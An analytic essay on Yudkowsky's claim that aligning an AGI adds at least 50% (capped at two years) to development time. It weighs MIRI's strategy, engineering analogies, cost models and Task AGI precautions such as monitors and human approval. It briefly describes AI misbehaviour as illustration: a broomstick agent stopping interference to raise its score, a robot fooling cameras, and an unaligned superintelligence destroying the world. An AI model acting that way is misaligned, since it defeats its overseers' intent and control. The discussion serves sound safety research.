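# Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that aligning an AGI adds significant development time

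## What the page claims and its place among MIRI's theses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and reason across most domains at or above human level. Aligning an AGI means building it so that running it produces the good outcomes its builders intend. Several developers may work towards AGI at the same time, and if alignment is slow, those who skip it may finish first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (22 February 2017) that a careful project would take at least 50% longer than one that took every shortcut, or at least two years longer, whichever is less.

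MIRI is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) described its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. It spent roughly $1.9 million in 2017 and was not trying to build AGI itself. Yudkowsky published his argument on Arbital, a website that its makers hoped would succeed Wikipedia. Arbital came to hold a good deal of writing on alignment and mathematics. The project closed in 2017, and the team behind LessWrong, a discussion forum, later moved Arbital's public pages to the forum with MIRI's help (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*).

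Yudkowsky was answering several unnamed questioners. They had accepted the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any level of intelligence can pursue almost any goal, but they mostly doubted that an aligned AGI would take much longer to develop than an unaligned one. He called the page an overview of possible places of disagreement and asked near the end what he was missing. The page has little to persuade readers who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to become benevolent by itself, because Yudkowsky treats that dispute as settled.

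### The proposition and its conditions

The Arbital page presents a "votable proposition", a claim with a stated truth condition, comparing two "reasonably attainable development paths". On Path 1, a responsible project creates "an aligned advanced AI", hurrying where it can but staying careful enough to keep its probability of success above 25%. On Path 2, a project "cutting all possible corners" produces "an unaligned unlimited superintelligence". Both projects have access to the same ideas and discoveries about AGI capabilities, and to similar computing resources. The proposition is true if, in the "default / ordinary / modal case" under these assumptions, the careful project needs at least 50% more serial time than the corner-cutting one, or two years more, whichever is less.

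If T is the time the corner-cutting project takes, the development-time claim is:

careful time ≥ T + min(0.5T, 2 years)

| Corner-cutting project (T) | Half of T | Least extra time | Least time for the careful project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 1 year | 3 years |
| 4 years | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2 years | 12 years |
| 20 years | 10 years | 2 years | 22 years |

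The two limits are equal for a four-year project. For longer projects the required addition stays at two years, which is 20% of a ten-year project and 10% of a twenty-year one. Later on the page, Yudkowsky restates the claim without the cap, as "at least 50% more development time". He also invites the reader to ask a project manager whether a critical feature touching every part of the software could take just 10% more time, and clearly expects the answer to be no. But for a project of twenty years or more, an extra 10% would satisfy the formal proposition. The formal version is therefore easier to defend, and it is the one to test.

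Serial time is the calendar time taken by steps that must follow one another, which more staff or more computers cannot shorten. The claim concerns only serial time, so even if alignment tripled a project's budget or made the finished system slower and less useful, that would not count towards it. Because both projects have the same ideas and computing resources, worse hardware or a missing insight about capabilities cannot explain the careful project's delay. However, Yudkowsky does not say whether the teams have equal staff or how much either knows about alignment when it begins.

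A 25% chance of success is a low bar, since the careful project could still fail three times in four. A team that wanted much better odds would presumably need even longer. The condition also assumes that some attainable path reaches 25%. If alignment were so hard that no hurried project could reach that level, there would be no Path 1 and so no comparison to make. The word "modal" means the claim is about the most likely case, so one lucky team that aligned its system quickly would not refute it.

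Yudkowsky does not say when to start measuring T, and the choice considerably changes how much extra time the proposition requires. T could easily exceed ten years if measured from the founding of a company, in which case the two-year cap would apply, but it might be very short if measured from the moment a team knows how to build AGI. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, imagined such a moment in a list he wrote in July 2017, *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. His fictional developer could have a recursively self-improving system within a year if it ignored the consequences. With T at one year, the careful project would need to take only six months longer for the proposition to hold. Measuring from a later point also leaves out any alignment research finished beforehand.

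### Two systems of different power

As worded, the claim compares a corner-cutting project that has to reach *unlimited* superintelligence with a careful project that has to reach only an "advanced AI", which could be much weaker, such as an AGI that carries out limited orders. Summaries often describe it instead as a comparison between an aligned and an unaligned system of equal capability.

This means more has to be true for the claim to hold. Suppose the corner-cutting project could match the careful project's system after three years and needs a fourth year to reach superintelligence. T is then four years, and for the claim to hold, the careful project must take at least six, even though it doesn't have to reach superintelligence. Alignment would then at least double the time needed to reach the careful project's level of capability, from three years to six or more.

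How much this matters depends on the gap between the first advanced AI and unlimited superintelligence. If a corner-cutting team can get from the first level to the second in weeks by letting its system improve itself, the equal-capability summary is only slightly misleading. If the gap is several years, a careful project could stop at the first level and finish before its rival, and the proposition would be false even though alignment had added a lot of time. Showing that alignment adds 50% at equal capability is therefore not enough to establish Yudkowsky's claim. But if his proposition is true, so is the equal-capability version, because the corner-cutting project reaches the weaker level no later than the stronger one.

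### Orthogonality and complexity of value

Yudkowsky's questioners already granted orthogonality, and the rest of the argument starts from it. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* works through the standard example at length, a machine that wants paperclips. How many paperclips a plan would produce, and which plan would produce more, are questions of fact. If aliens paid a person a million dollars per paperclip, that person would have no special trouble thinking about these questions. An agent that simply wanted paperclips could do the same thinking without being paid. The weak form of the thesis is that such an agent exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that the only difficulty it faces is that of the goal itself. Nor would the agent change its goal on reflection, because it would judge any proposed change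 by the number of paperclips that would follow, and a change towards human welfare would score badly.

For a developer, this means that general intelligence does not by itself give a system good goals. Orthogonality is a claim about which designs are possible, and Yudkowsky is explicit that it need not hold for every architecture or every way of building an agent. It does not settle how much work it takes to supply good goals. One can accept it and still believe that good behaviour is a small addition at the end of the project, which seems to be roughly what the questioners believed. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky concedes that if the right thing were very simple to encode, a nice AI might not be especially hard to build.

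His reason for thinking otherwise is the complexity of value. No short rule captures what humans care about, so an AI that had to do the right thing with no further information from people once built would need preferences that contain a great deal of information. He illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, justice and adventure. The items look reducible to one another until something optimises hard for one of them. More freedom often makes people happier, but a powerful machine that optimised only for happiness would get more of it by filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness, and freedom would be lost.

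Yudkowsky divides the thesis into three parts. Human values consist of many independent facts (intrinsic complexity), no elegant principle or simple instruction can replace them (incompressibility), and a small error can lose nearly all the value (fragility). If a full description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. For example, the missing bytes might contain the requirement that somebody be conscious of the happy life.

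Yudkowsky thinks factual reasoning, unlike values, has a simple core, something like preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped humans to find fruit and avoid snakes, yet they became able to discover general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well on a varied set of moral problems may still go wrong on the next unfamiliar one. A project that cuts corners can rely on its system's competence to spread to new problems, but a careful project needs extra time to build ways for the system to learn values and more ways to catch and correct mistakes.

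On the Arbital page about development time, Yudkowsky writes that denying the premises behind his claim would imply "easy specifiability of a decision function" suitable for an unlimited superintelligence, which could greatly reduce the need for several demanding principles of development. His case against easy specification is the complexity of value, and it is reasonable but incomplete. To argue that human values are incompressible, he relies mainly on a counting argument, that most long strings of data have no short description, and he grants that no single demonstration rules out every simple proposal. The thesis also concerns what programmers could write down in advance, and leaves open how fast a machine could learn human values from human data. Neither thesis includes an amount of time, so the figure of 50% needs separate support.

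### The value achievement dilemma and pivotal acts

Arbital files the development-time page under the broader heading *Value achievement dilemma*, the question of how intelligent life from Earth can achieve an acceptable share of its potential value, through AI or by other means. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have suggested that such life has two stable end states, extinction and superintelligence. Superintelligence can go well, or it can leave a misaligned machine pursuing some worthless goal forever. The dangers on the way include engineered viruses, wars fought with nanotechnology, and careless developers whose unaligned AI improves itself explosively.

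Any alternative to aligned AI must be easier or safer than the easiest useful form of the alignment problem, and it must change the overall situation enough to open a clear path to a good outcome. Arbital gives the example of an AI that is sealed inside several layers of simulation and is allowed to output only formal proofs, which a separate program checks. Such a machine might be quite safe, but it fails the second requirement because nobody has a plan in which knowing that certain theorems have proofs saves the world.

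The development-time page sits under the same heading as a page on pivotal acts, which are actions that greatly change the strategic situation, such as preventing other projects from building a destructive AGI. The two topics are related. If Yudkowsky is right, and a careful project and a corner-cutting one start at the same time with the same ideas and similar computers, the corner-cutting project will finish first and its AGI will be unaligned and unlimited. A careful project can finish first only if it was already ahead. Even then its rivals keep working, so it has to use its system to stop them, or persuade somebody else to stop them, before they catch up. If alignment took no extra time, careful developers would not be systematically slower, and the case for needing a large lead would be much weaker.

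### The lead a careful project would need

MIRI set out this reasoning in December 2017, in the strategic part of its fundraising appeal. It worked backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would first need a stable period in which to decide what it wants, and before that, an end to the period of acute risk from AGI. MIRI thought the most likely way to end that risk was with technology developed using a "minimal aligned AGI", one with only as much capability as the task requires. To build it, a project would need a technological edge over others and a thorough understanding of its own system. That understanding would require leading researchers to steer early towards kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to align. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that these steps describe what MIRI would be least surprised to see, given that things turn out well, and not MIRI's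 own plan of work, as some readers had thought.

Development time matters at two points in this chain. The leading project needs a lead large enough to "afford to spend a substantial amount of time on safety measures". MIRI also thought that, with most approaches to AGI, developers who left alignment until later would face "long, multi-year delays". This second point is about trying to align an approach that already works, so the comparison differs slightly from the one on Arbital. Still, a delay of several years meets or exceeds the most that the Arbital proposition ever requires. MIRI allowed for exceptions and directed its research at helping developers find them, so it evidently thought that good choices made early enough could reduce the delay.

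According to the preface to Soares's *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, he and Yudkowsky expected the first AGI developers to meet many difficulties that would force them to stop and redesign, recode or retrain large parts of the system, so that alignment "adds significant development time". By default, less cautious groups would then race ahead. Its proposed remedy is a highly safety-conscious group that can hope to reach AGI with a lead of more than a year, partly by accumulating unpublished ideas.

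Yudkowsky gave similar figures in November 2017, when an AI researcher asked him what a good AGI project would look like. His answer, an informal list in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, covers trustworthy command, secrecy about research, security against theft, commitment to the common good, a deep grasp of the alignment problem, and resources. The project must have the resources to produce a lead of at least a year over less cautious competitors. He required a two-year lead over everyone else for the grade "adequate". His "unrealistic" grade describes a single worldwide project that could take ten or more extra years to ensure alignment.

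If the careful project's delay were exactly the formula's minimum, a one-year lead would cover it only where T is two years or less, and a two-year lead would cover it for any T. The real delay could be longer, and Yudkowsky expected it to exceed the minimum in the last stretch of development. In his main scenario, a careful project must spend at least a year with an AGI that it cannot yet align well enough for even a minimal pivotal act. Throughout that year, anyone with the code could remove the safety measures, run the system at full power and destroy the world "immediately". If T is measured from when that becomes possible, T and the minimum delay are both close to zero, yet Yudkowsky expected a delay of a year or more. He also guessed that if the key ideas leaked, others could build an unalignable AGI with a tenth of the labour and in less time.

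So the strategy requires a delay that comes late, when rivals are close behind and a dangerous system is already within reach. The Arbital proposition does not specify when the delay comes. Two extra years of design at the start of a ten-year project would make it true without creating the dangerous year that Yudkowsky describes. He gives no data for that year, and the 2017 documents are not independent support for one another, because they all come from the same few people at MIRI.

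By the time of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI's leading answer to how things might go well had become worldwide coordination to prevent the creation of powerful AGIs for long enough to develop other routes, such as enhancing human intelligence.

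## The argument from other engineering projects

Yudkowsky's first line of argument is an outside view, meaning that he estimates the project from how similar projects have gone. He starts from the premise that strong demands for safety or reliability usually add at least 50% to development time. An aligned AGI would face several such demands at once, so a delay of that size is the normal thing to expect. On the Arbital page he lists six demands and thinks that a strong version of any one of them would ordinarily be enough:

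- safety of any kind (3a)
- robust behaviour in new situations that allow one attempt and no advance test (3b)
- robust behaviour under strong forces (3c)
- reliable avoidance of a single catastrophic failure (3d)
- resilience when strong optimisation pushes the system into unusual states (3e)
- conformity to complicated details of what the user wants (3f)

Anyone who accepts orthogonality and the complexity of value will readily grant that building an aligned AGI involves several of these demands. Its builders want something complicated, a single failure could be irreversible, and they cannot test the system at full power before first using it that way. Yudkowsky adds in a comment that some project managers would call it extraordinarily lucky if a system with two or more of these demands avoided a 50% delay.

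He also names five ways such demands add development time. Developers have more to build, including whole modules, properties that must hold everywhere and many small functions (4a). They have to spend longer shaping the system towards a complicated target (4b), get each change through a longer chain of approval (4c), and test the system for longer and in more depth (4d). They also have to give up quick solutions that would be fine if failure did not matter (4e).

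All of this is plausible, but the number is weakly supported. Yudkowsky bases it on nine comparisons that seem obvious to him, and gives no schedule for any. Only two, OpenBSD (a security-focused operating system) and surgery on humans, are explicitly about time. He compares the surgery with equally complex operations on large plants, where killing the plant 10% of the time would be acceptable. Most of the rest concern cost, effort or difficulty. For example, he says that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. His claim is about serial time, so these examples support it only if the extra cost, effort or difficulty also made development take longer.

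### Space shuttle software

One of the nine comparisons is that NASA wrote almost entirely bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. The space shuttle's flight software fits this description best. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) describes a group of 260 people who maintained the 420,000-line program on $35 million a year. The last three versions had one error each and the last eleven had 17 in total, while commercial programs of similar complexity would have had about 5,000.

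Fishman counts the group among the most expensive in the country per line of code but doesn't say how many times more it spent than others. His figures work out to about $83 per line per year for maintaining and revising an existing program. Tomayko (1988) recounts in *Computers in Spaceflight* that NASA originally expected to pay $20 million for the software but spent about $200 million. He attributes the increase to more than 2,000 changes in requirements before the first flight in 1981. Neither account supports a factor of 100, for which Yudkowsky cites no source.

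Even if the factor were right, the software need not have taken 100 times as long, because money can pay for people to work in parallel. Each major update of the shuttle software took up to 28 months, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). NASA still got about one a year, because work on several updates overlapped. Such overlap would not help the developers of a first AGI, since they would be waiting for a single release.

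Testing took up much of the schedule. A change typically spent about nine months in the contractor's simulators and another six in a NASA laboratory, according to SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross*. If those fifteen months were part of a 28-month update, a less careful team would have had to cut a little over nine of them to make the careful schedule 50% longer than its own. That seems possible for a team with minimal standards, although the 15-month and 28-month figures come from different periods and even a careless team has to test whether its program runs. So the shuttle gives Yudkowsky some support on calendar time, though much less than the factor of 100 suggests.

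Care can also save time. About a third of the shuttle group's work came before anyone wrote code, and a change affecting 1.5% of the program had 2,500 pages of specifications. John Munson of the University of Idaho told Fishman that elsewhere 80% of the cost of software came after the first version, because developers had not got it right. A team that needs a working program may therefore lose some of the time it gained by skipping the planning.

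### OpenBSD and the "Security Mindset" dialogues

Yudkowsky guesses on the Arbital page that OpenBSD's process for approving code added "a lot more than 50%" to the time per function point, a unit of what a program does for its users. He developed the comparison in two fictional dialogues in November 2017. In the first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security professional called Coral explains why attackers make software much harder to write. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Random inputs, even a billion a second, would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might find one on purpose. Coral thinks the search for unusual states is what matters, whoever or whatever carries it out. This is demand 3e, and it is why Yudkowsky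 thinks computer security resembles alignment. An AGI that searches hard for ways to reach a goal may find states its programmers never imagined.

In the second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. She asks her friend Coral whether the company could make them secure in a couple of extra weeks. Coral answers with a figure, the same minimum delay as in the Arbital proposition, and calls it "a very, very optimistic lower bound", but she applies it to any novel system that has to be robust. She also assumes that the careful and careless projects have the same people, and does not require the careless one to build something more powerful. She offers no new data, so the dialogue adds no evidence for the estimate.

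Amber then asks whether good security practice might make a project so much cleaner that it finishes first. Coral replies that OpenBSD's developers do not produce code faster than those of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, and that a careless team with the same tools could speed up any careful method by leaving out the care. This is a good answer to the point about planning, provided that the careless team knows which steps it can safely drop. It shows that the careful project should not be faster, but it does not show that the project must be 50% slower.

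Coral also says that OpenBSD cannot do a tenth of what Ubuntu does, because its developers could not review that much code. This weakens the comparison as evidence about total time, because if a secure system takes three times as long per function but has a tenth of the functions, it will be finished sooner. A careful AGI project might also limit what its system can do, since under the Arbital proposition it can stop at a weaker system than its rival's.

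One reader of the dialogue thought the OpenBSD analogy was wrong. Coral insists that developers must build every part of a secure system robustly, but Qubes, another security-focused operating system, runs programs in separate compartments. To a first approximation, only the hypervisor, the layer that keeps the compartments apart, has to be correct. The reader also cited PayPal, which succeeded largely by fighting fraud its founders had not foreseen. Another participant answered that MIRI researchers already routinely separated trusted from untrusted parts.

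This is a good objection to Coral's claim about operating systems. Isolation can greatly reduce how much code has to be developed slowly, and alignment researchers might find a similar shortcut. Isolation may help less with an AGI, which has to affect the world outside its compartment to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. PayPal is a weaker counterexample, because the company could lose money to fraudsters, learn from it and carry on. Neither Yudkowsky nor the critic gives a schedule for OpenBSD or Qubes, so the exchange gives no reason to raise or lower the 50% figure.

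### Space probes and the 2025 book

A space probe is a better example than an operating system of a project that must succeed on the first attempt, because engineers can do little to repair it after launch. Yudkowsky says that launching one usually calls for extraordinary extra checking and testing. A small software error helped destroy Mariner 1, which NASA launched towards Venus in 1962. One of its two radar systems failed during launch, but the flight could have succeeded with the other. However, the guidance software was missing a bar above one symbol, so the computer registered erratic motion that wasn't happening. Its corrections made the rocket actually swerve, and the range safety officer destroyed it about four and a half minutes into the flight, as Air & Space's *Practicing Safe Software* recounts.

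The loss shows how a tiny error can stay hidden until a second fault exposes it, but not how much longer careful preparation takes. NASA also had a second spacecraft ready, Mariner 2, which launched about five weeks later and reached Venus. An AGI project that could not survive its first failure could not rely on a backup in this way, so it would have to do all its checking before launch.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to these comparisons in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They discuss space probes, which are out of reach once launched; nuclear reactors, where a runaway reaction can outpace the operators; and computer security, where attackers look for the one case the designers missed. They argue that a superintelligence would combine these difficulties and that its makers understand it far less well than nuclear engineers understand a reactor. This is the Arbital argument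 about several demands at once, but it leads to a stronger conclusion, that the world should stop building such systems because nobody now knows how to do it safely. On that view, the careful project described in the 2017 proposition may not exist.

### A check with a software cost model

The Constructive Cost Model (COCOMO II) offers a way to turn extra effort into extra time. Its makers fitted it to 161 software projects. In the worked example in the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), a project of 100,000 lines takes 586.6 person-months, and the calendar time follows from the effort:

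months = 3.67 × (person-months)^0.328

The exponent is small because a project with more work usually hires more people. The model multiplies effort by a factor for required reliability, which is 0.82 if a failure would be a slight inconvenience and 1.26 if it would risk human life. Moving from the lowest rating to the highest therefore raises effort by 54% (1.26 / 0.82 = 1.54) and time by 15% (1.54^0.328 = 1.15). In the worked example, the less reliable program takes 27.8 months and the more reliable one takes 32.0. The difference is about four months, whereas Yudkowsky's proposition would require nearly 14.

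A 50% delay would require about 3.4 times as much effort. Reliability alone adds far less than that, but Yudkowsky's argument is about several demands together. The Center for Systems and Software Engineering (2020) lists Reifer's security multipliers, which range from 0.94 to 1.75. It warns that they rest on expert estimates and that nobody has validated them. Another model on the list, COSECMO, adds 20% to 80% to effort for a fairly high level of security assurance. COCOMO II also has a multiplier for the amount of test data, from 0.90 to 1.28. Combining these gives the following results.

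| Difference between the two projects | Effort | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, lowest to highest | 1.54 times | 1.15 times |
| Security, lowest to highest (Reifer) | 1.86 times | 1.23 times |
| Reliability and security | 2.86 times | 1.41 times |
| Reliability, security and test data | 4.06 times | 1.58 times |
| Yudkowsky's 100-fold cost, taken as effort | 100 times | 4.5 times |

The lower rows are rough, since the factors overlap and the last row lies far outside the data. Still, they suggest that ordinary software supports the second half of Yudkowsky's reasoning better than the first. One strong demand does not usually add 50% to the schedule, but three or four together might. In *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), interviewees in the German software industry describe the same kind of burden without measuring the delay. They named higher costs most often as an obstacle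 to secure software, and nearly as often they named extra workload, including coordination, documentation and testing.

There are good reasons to expect a first AGI project to take longer than COCOMO II predicts. The model's detailed version assumes that the developers have already settled the architecture, and the highest level on its reliability scale is a risk to human life. Its small exponent also assumes that extra people can share the extra work, but they can do so much less with a chain of approvals or a long test that has to finish before the next step begins.

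The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) explains that showing a failure rate of one in ten million per hour by testing alone would take longer than the software's working life. The shuttle group relied instead on a controlled process, which it had refined over 15 years using records of every fault. Builders of the first AGI would have no such history. If they have to invent their standards of care as they go, the delay could be far longer than any in the table, but we cannot estimate how long from data on ordinary software.

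### AI problems and the planning fallacy

Yudkowsky's second reference class is AI research, where problems have often proved harder than expected. He mentions the story that computer vision was once given to two undergraduates as a summer project. The actual plan, which Seymour Papert of MIT wrote in July 1966, was for a group of summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system. The system was eventually supposed to name objects by matching them against a list of known ones. Researchers were still working on that problem decades later. Yudkowsky concludes that people who have not worked on an AI problem guess too low and should raise their estimates.

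One objection is that a sufficiently advanced AGI would solve narrow problems such as vision without separate work. Yudkowsky grants that this may be true, but says that, given orthogonality, alignment remains a separate AI problem that nobody has yet fully faced. The comparison with other engineering projects is reasonable, but the well-known cases became famous because they went badly, and one story is not enough to tell how much to correct an estimate of development time.

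Yudkowsky suspects that those who doubt his claim are committing the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take even when similar tasks have run late. Someone who expects most surprises to be unpleasant should raise their estimate now, before knowing what the delays will be. He also recalls an experiment in which students gave the same answers for their best case and their average case, and the actual results were slightly worse than their worst case.

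The psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published the best-known study of this kind in 1994. They asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 27 if everything went as well as it could and 49 if everything went as badly as it could. They actually took 56 days, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. In a later study, the same researchers asked students for dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date.

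Yudkowsky therefore remembers the worst case correctly, but the thesis students' realistic estimates were about a week longer than their best-case ones. The rest of his recollection is closer to work by Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues, who argued in 2000 that people's ordinary plans resemble best-case scenarios. In several of their experiments, participants described a pessimistic scenario before predicting when they would finish a task. This did not change their predictions, and they rated the pessimistic scenarios as less plausible than the optimistic ones.

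These experiments are good evidence that people underestimate how long their own work will take, but weaker evidence about the difference between two projects, because a team that cuts corners will overrun too. Suppose a developer expects an unaligned system to take four years and alignment to take one more. If both parts overrun by the same 64% as the theses, they take about 6.5 years and 1.6 years. Alignment still adds 25%, too little to satisfy the proposition. The planning fallacy supports Yudkowsky's claim only if people underestimate alignment more than the rest of the work, or if overruns push the extra work past two years. He could fairly argue that people do underestimate alignment more, since it is the newer problem, but the student experiments do not test this.

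Newby-Clark and colleagues found that participants did consider pessimistic scenarios when predicting how long somebody else would need. Yudkowsky's questioners were mostly judging someone else's hypothetical project, so the experiments are a weak reason to think them biased. The experiments are a better reason to distrust an AGI developer's forecast of how quickly its own safety work will go.

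## The work that alignment would add

Yudkowsky's second line of argument is an inside view: he estimates the delay from the specific steps alignment would require. He begins by arguing on Arbital that people can build things that work without fully understanding them, but that the successful ones were usually much stronger than they needed to be. Some Roman bridges have stood for two thousand years, which their builders probably never intended. Building a bridge that is only just strong enough takes more knowledge.

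A team that builds an AGI on a short schedule will not understand it well enough to know which part is close to failing, so it has to over-engineer everything instead of strengthening only the weak part. Yudkowsky's example is the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The example is imperfect, because engineers at the company that made the boosters had warned about the seals before the launch and their managers overruled them. The disaster therefore illustrates the need to stop when something looks wrong at least as well as the need to over-engineer.

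The argument is a good reason to expect extra work in every part of the system, but it doesn't show how much. The calendar time this work would add depends on what the precautions are and how many of them developers can work on in parallel.

### The precautions and their cost in time

A corner-cutting team can use a large neural network wherever one works, but a careful team has to find a more transparent method wherever safety depends on understanding what a component does. That method may take longer to build or may not exist yet. The careful team also has to adapt each new optimisation technique to the limits on the rest of the system, and then everyone has to check that it isn't dangerous. Aligning the AGI's actual values, rather than giving it a reward button or training it to obey orders, requires building additional functions.

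The limit on self-improvement could add the most time. Yudkowsky would let the AGI optimise only those parts of itself that are small, fairly safe and not vital for people to understand. The programmers would therefore have to write functions that a rival's AGI could produce by improving itself. Suppose one such function takes the programmers a year and would take an unrestricted AGI a month. The 11-month difference alone would delay a 22-month project by 50%. The example assumes an AGI that already programs much faster than people. The careful project might not need the function, since it can stop at a weaker system.

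The careful team also has to build tools that show what the AGI is thinking, and perhaps a second, largely separate AI that checks the first for problems. Yudkowsky suggests training the second AI's safety-related concepts on different data, presumably so that the two don't make the same mistakes. A separate group could build much of this while others work on the main system, so it might take a lot of labour but cause little delay until the monitors find a problem.

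Human checks are harder to speed up. In some of the designs Yudkowsky has in mind, people approve every major event and the system handles only minor ones alone, so it can't go faster than the people approving. Before the AGI acts, programmers would question it at length about the consequences it expects, while colleagues slowed it down to read its thoughts. The team would also test more (Yudkowsky's "a tad more" is clearly an understatement). When something strange happened, the team would stop to find out why instead of trying patches until the program ran again.

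Yudkowsky would also rule out renting computers from Amazon, because he would not trust the company with the code and would want to keep the AGI off the internet. This is weaker support for his claim, since his proposition assumes that both projects have similar computing resources. Only the time needed to set up private machines could count, and a developer with its own data centres would lose little. But giving up self-improvement may increase the need for computers. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI made of algorithms that people understand, which might get its advantage from running on a very large cluster, such as Google's or Amazon's.

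Yudkowsky does not say how long any of these precautions would take. Human checks, longer tests and pauses to investigate would most clearly add serial time.

### The minimality principle

A careful project can save some time by building less. According to Yudkowsky's *Minimality principle* (2017), the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents later AGIs from destroying the world, which he imagines would otherwise happen six months later. He measures danger by the thinking a plan requires, not by how risky its physical steps look. A plan to build powerful nanotechnology might therefore be safer than a plan to persuade governments, if persuading them required the AGI to understand and influence people in great detail.

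The same rule applies inside the system. Asking "How can I achieve this, using strategies from any field at all?" is dangerous, though the AGI may sometimes need to do it. Its designers would make most routine operations search within one field. They would keep wider searches rare and visible, and require people to approve each one and check the result.

Developers don't have to align capabilities they leave out, so minimality reduces the amount of work, but they still need to take just as much care over what remains. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that MIRI wanted developers to both limit capabilities and over-engineer for safety, because a good plan should work or fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than they intended. The wider searches also need permissions and checks that a team cutting corners would leave out.

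### An AGI that carries out tasks

The Arbital list assumes the careful project is building a Task AGI, which follows a series of human orders, each achievable with bounded effort and resources. Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons a safe genie might be easier to build. A genie can ask its users questions before and during a task. It needs only enough power for the task, while a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. It may also be easier to describe a safe way of curing cancer, one that doesn't kill the patients, than to describe everything people value. Even so, the page says these advantages would only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and it warns that users would be constantly tempted to misuse a genie.

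A genie also needs restrictions in every part of its work. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of an AGI told to paint all the cars on Earth pink. It must not paint everything else pink in case some of it counts as a car, run over people in the way, or choose a poisonous paint because it is cheaper. If it builds tiny machines to do the painting, the abort button must stop them too. It must ask before it develops new technology, and it must not build another AI that lacks these limits. Even if told to change as little as possible, the AGI might freeze everything within reach or alter people's brains so that nobody notices the paint.

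Limiting how much effort an AI puts into a task is difficult too. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse has a broomstick fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m. and 0 if it isn't, and it maximizes its expected score. The goal is limited in space and time and has a maximum score, but the broomstick can keep raising its chance of success, say from 99.9% to 99.99%, by adding water or stopping anyone who might interfere. Telling it to carry out any plan with at least a 95% chance of success removes that incentive. Such a plan could still flood the workshop, so the designers need a separate limit on side effects.

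Choosing a Task AGI therefore saves time compared with building an aligned sovereign, but adds work compared with building an unaligned system. The development-time claim depends on the second comparison. The saving over a sovereign is uncertain. In the discussion below the Task AGI page, Yudkowsky thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign would be much harder to build. He also thought it possible that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify and to keep doing it, in which case a sovereign would be only about 1% harder. Arguably, "without harmful side effects" already contains much of what people value, so a team building a Task AGI would have to solve most of the same problem.

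### Asking people or predicting them

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the same discussion that a genie would need people for every medium-term or long-term decision, which would "rapidly become impractical". To decide well, those people might need advice from other AI systems, which would also need human decisions. If each decision required ten more, three rounds would add over 1,000 decisions. Christiano thought the effort could grow exponentially like this, rather than by a fixed factor such as 100. He preferred a system that predicts what its users would say and only occasionally asks them.

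Yudkowsky replied that they disagreed about how hard it is to predict people correctly in every case that matters. He thought it was plausibly much easier to build a cautious genie that could make a burrito without knowing what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. In a later comment, Yudkowsky (2015) imagined ten barrels that a person can see into and an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. To the person, this is an obvious mistake, although the prediction was reasonable given what the AI had seen. He argued that people should stay involved because of such cases.

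Christiano thought most mistakes of this kind would be harmless. The system might do something its users didn't quite want, but it would not start pursuing alien goals, and it would be very unlikely to predict that they would order their own deaths. Yudkowsky argued that such a system could kill its users even if its prediction was correct, because it might foresee that they would approve an extreme plan by mistake.

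Constant consultation would make a finished Task AGI less useful, but it delays development only if the team has to do it during training, testing or preparation for deployment. Christiano's alternative matters more to the claim, because the careful project has much less to build if systems can learn most of what Yudkowsky wanted programmers to build in.

Christiano gave a small example in the comments on Yudkowsky's pink-cars page. A robot that was meant to put a block in a slot learned instead to hold the block far from the slot, where it looked to the cameras as if it was inside. Christiano believed the researchers had solved this by also giving the system the positions of the robot's joints. That sounds like a quick fix, but the researchers had the advantage of being able to see the failure and safely try again.

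Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much extra work alignment takes, but he wrote that all of the approaches they were discussing "still involve a lot of extra work" and that his own required solving several big research problems. He regarded the difficulty of learning these things as an empirical question. Yudkowsky (2016) worried that experiments might not answer it before the critical stage, because a simple system can seem to have learned a concept perfectly if its tests closely resemble its training.

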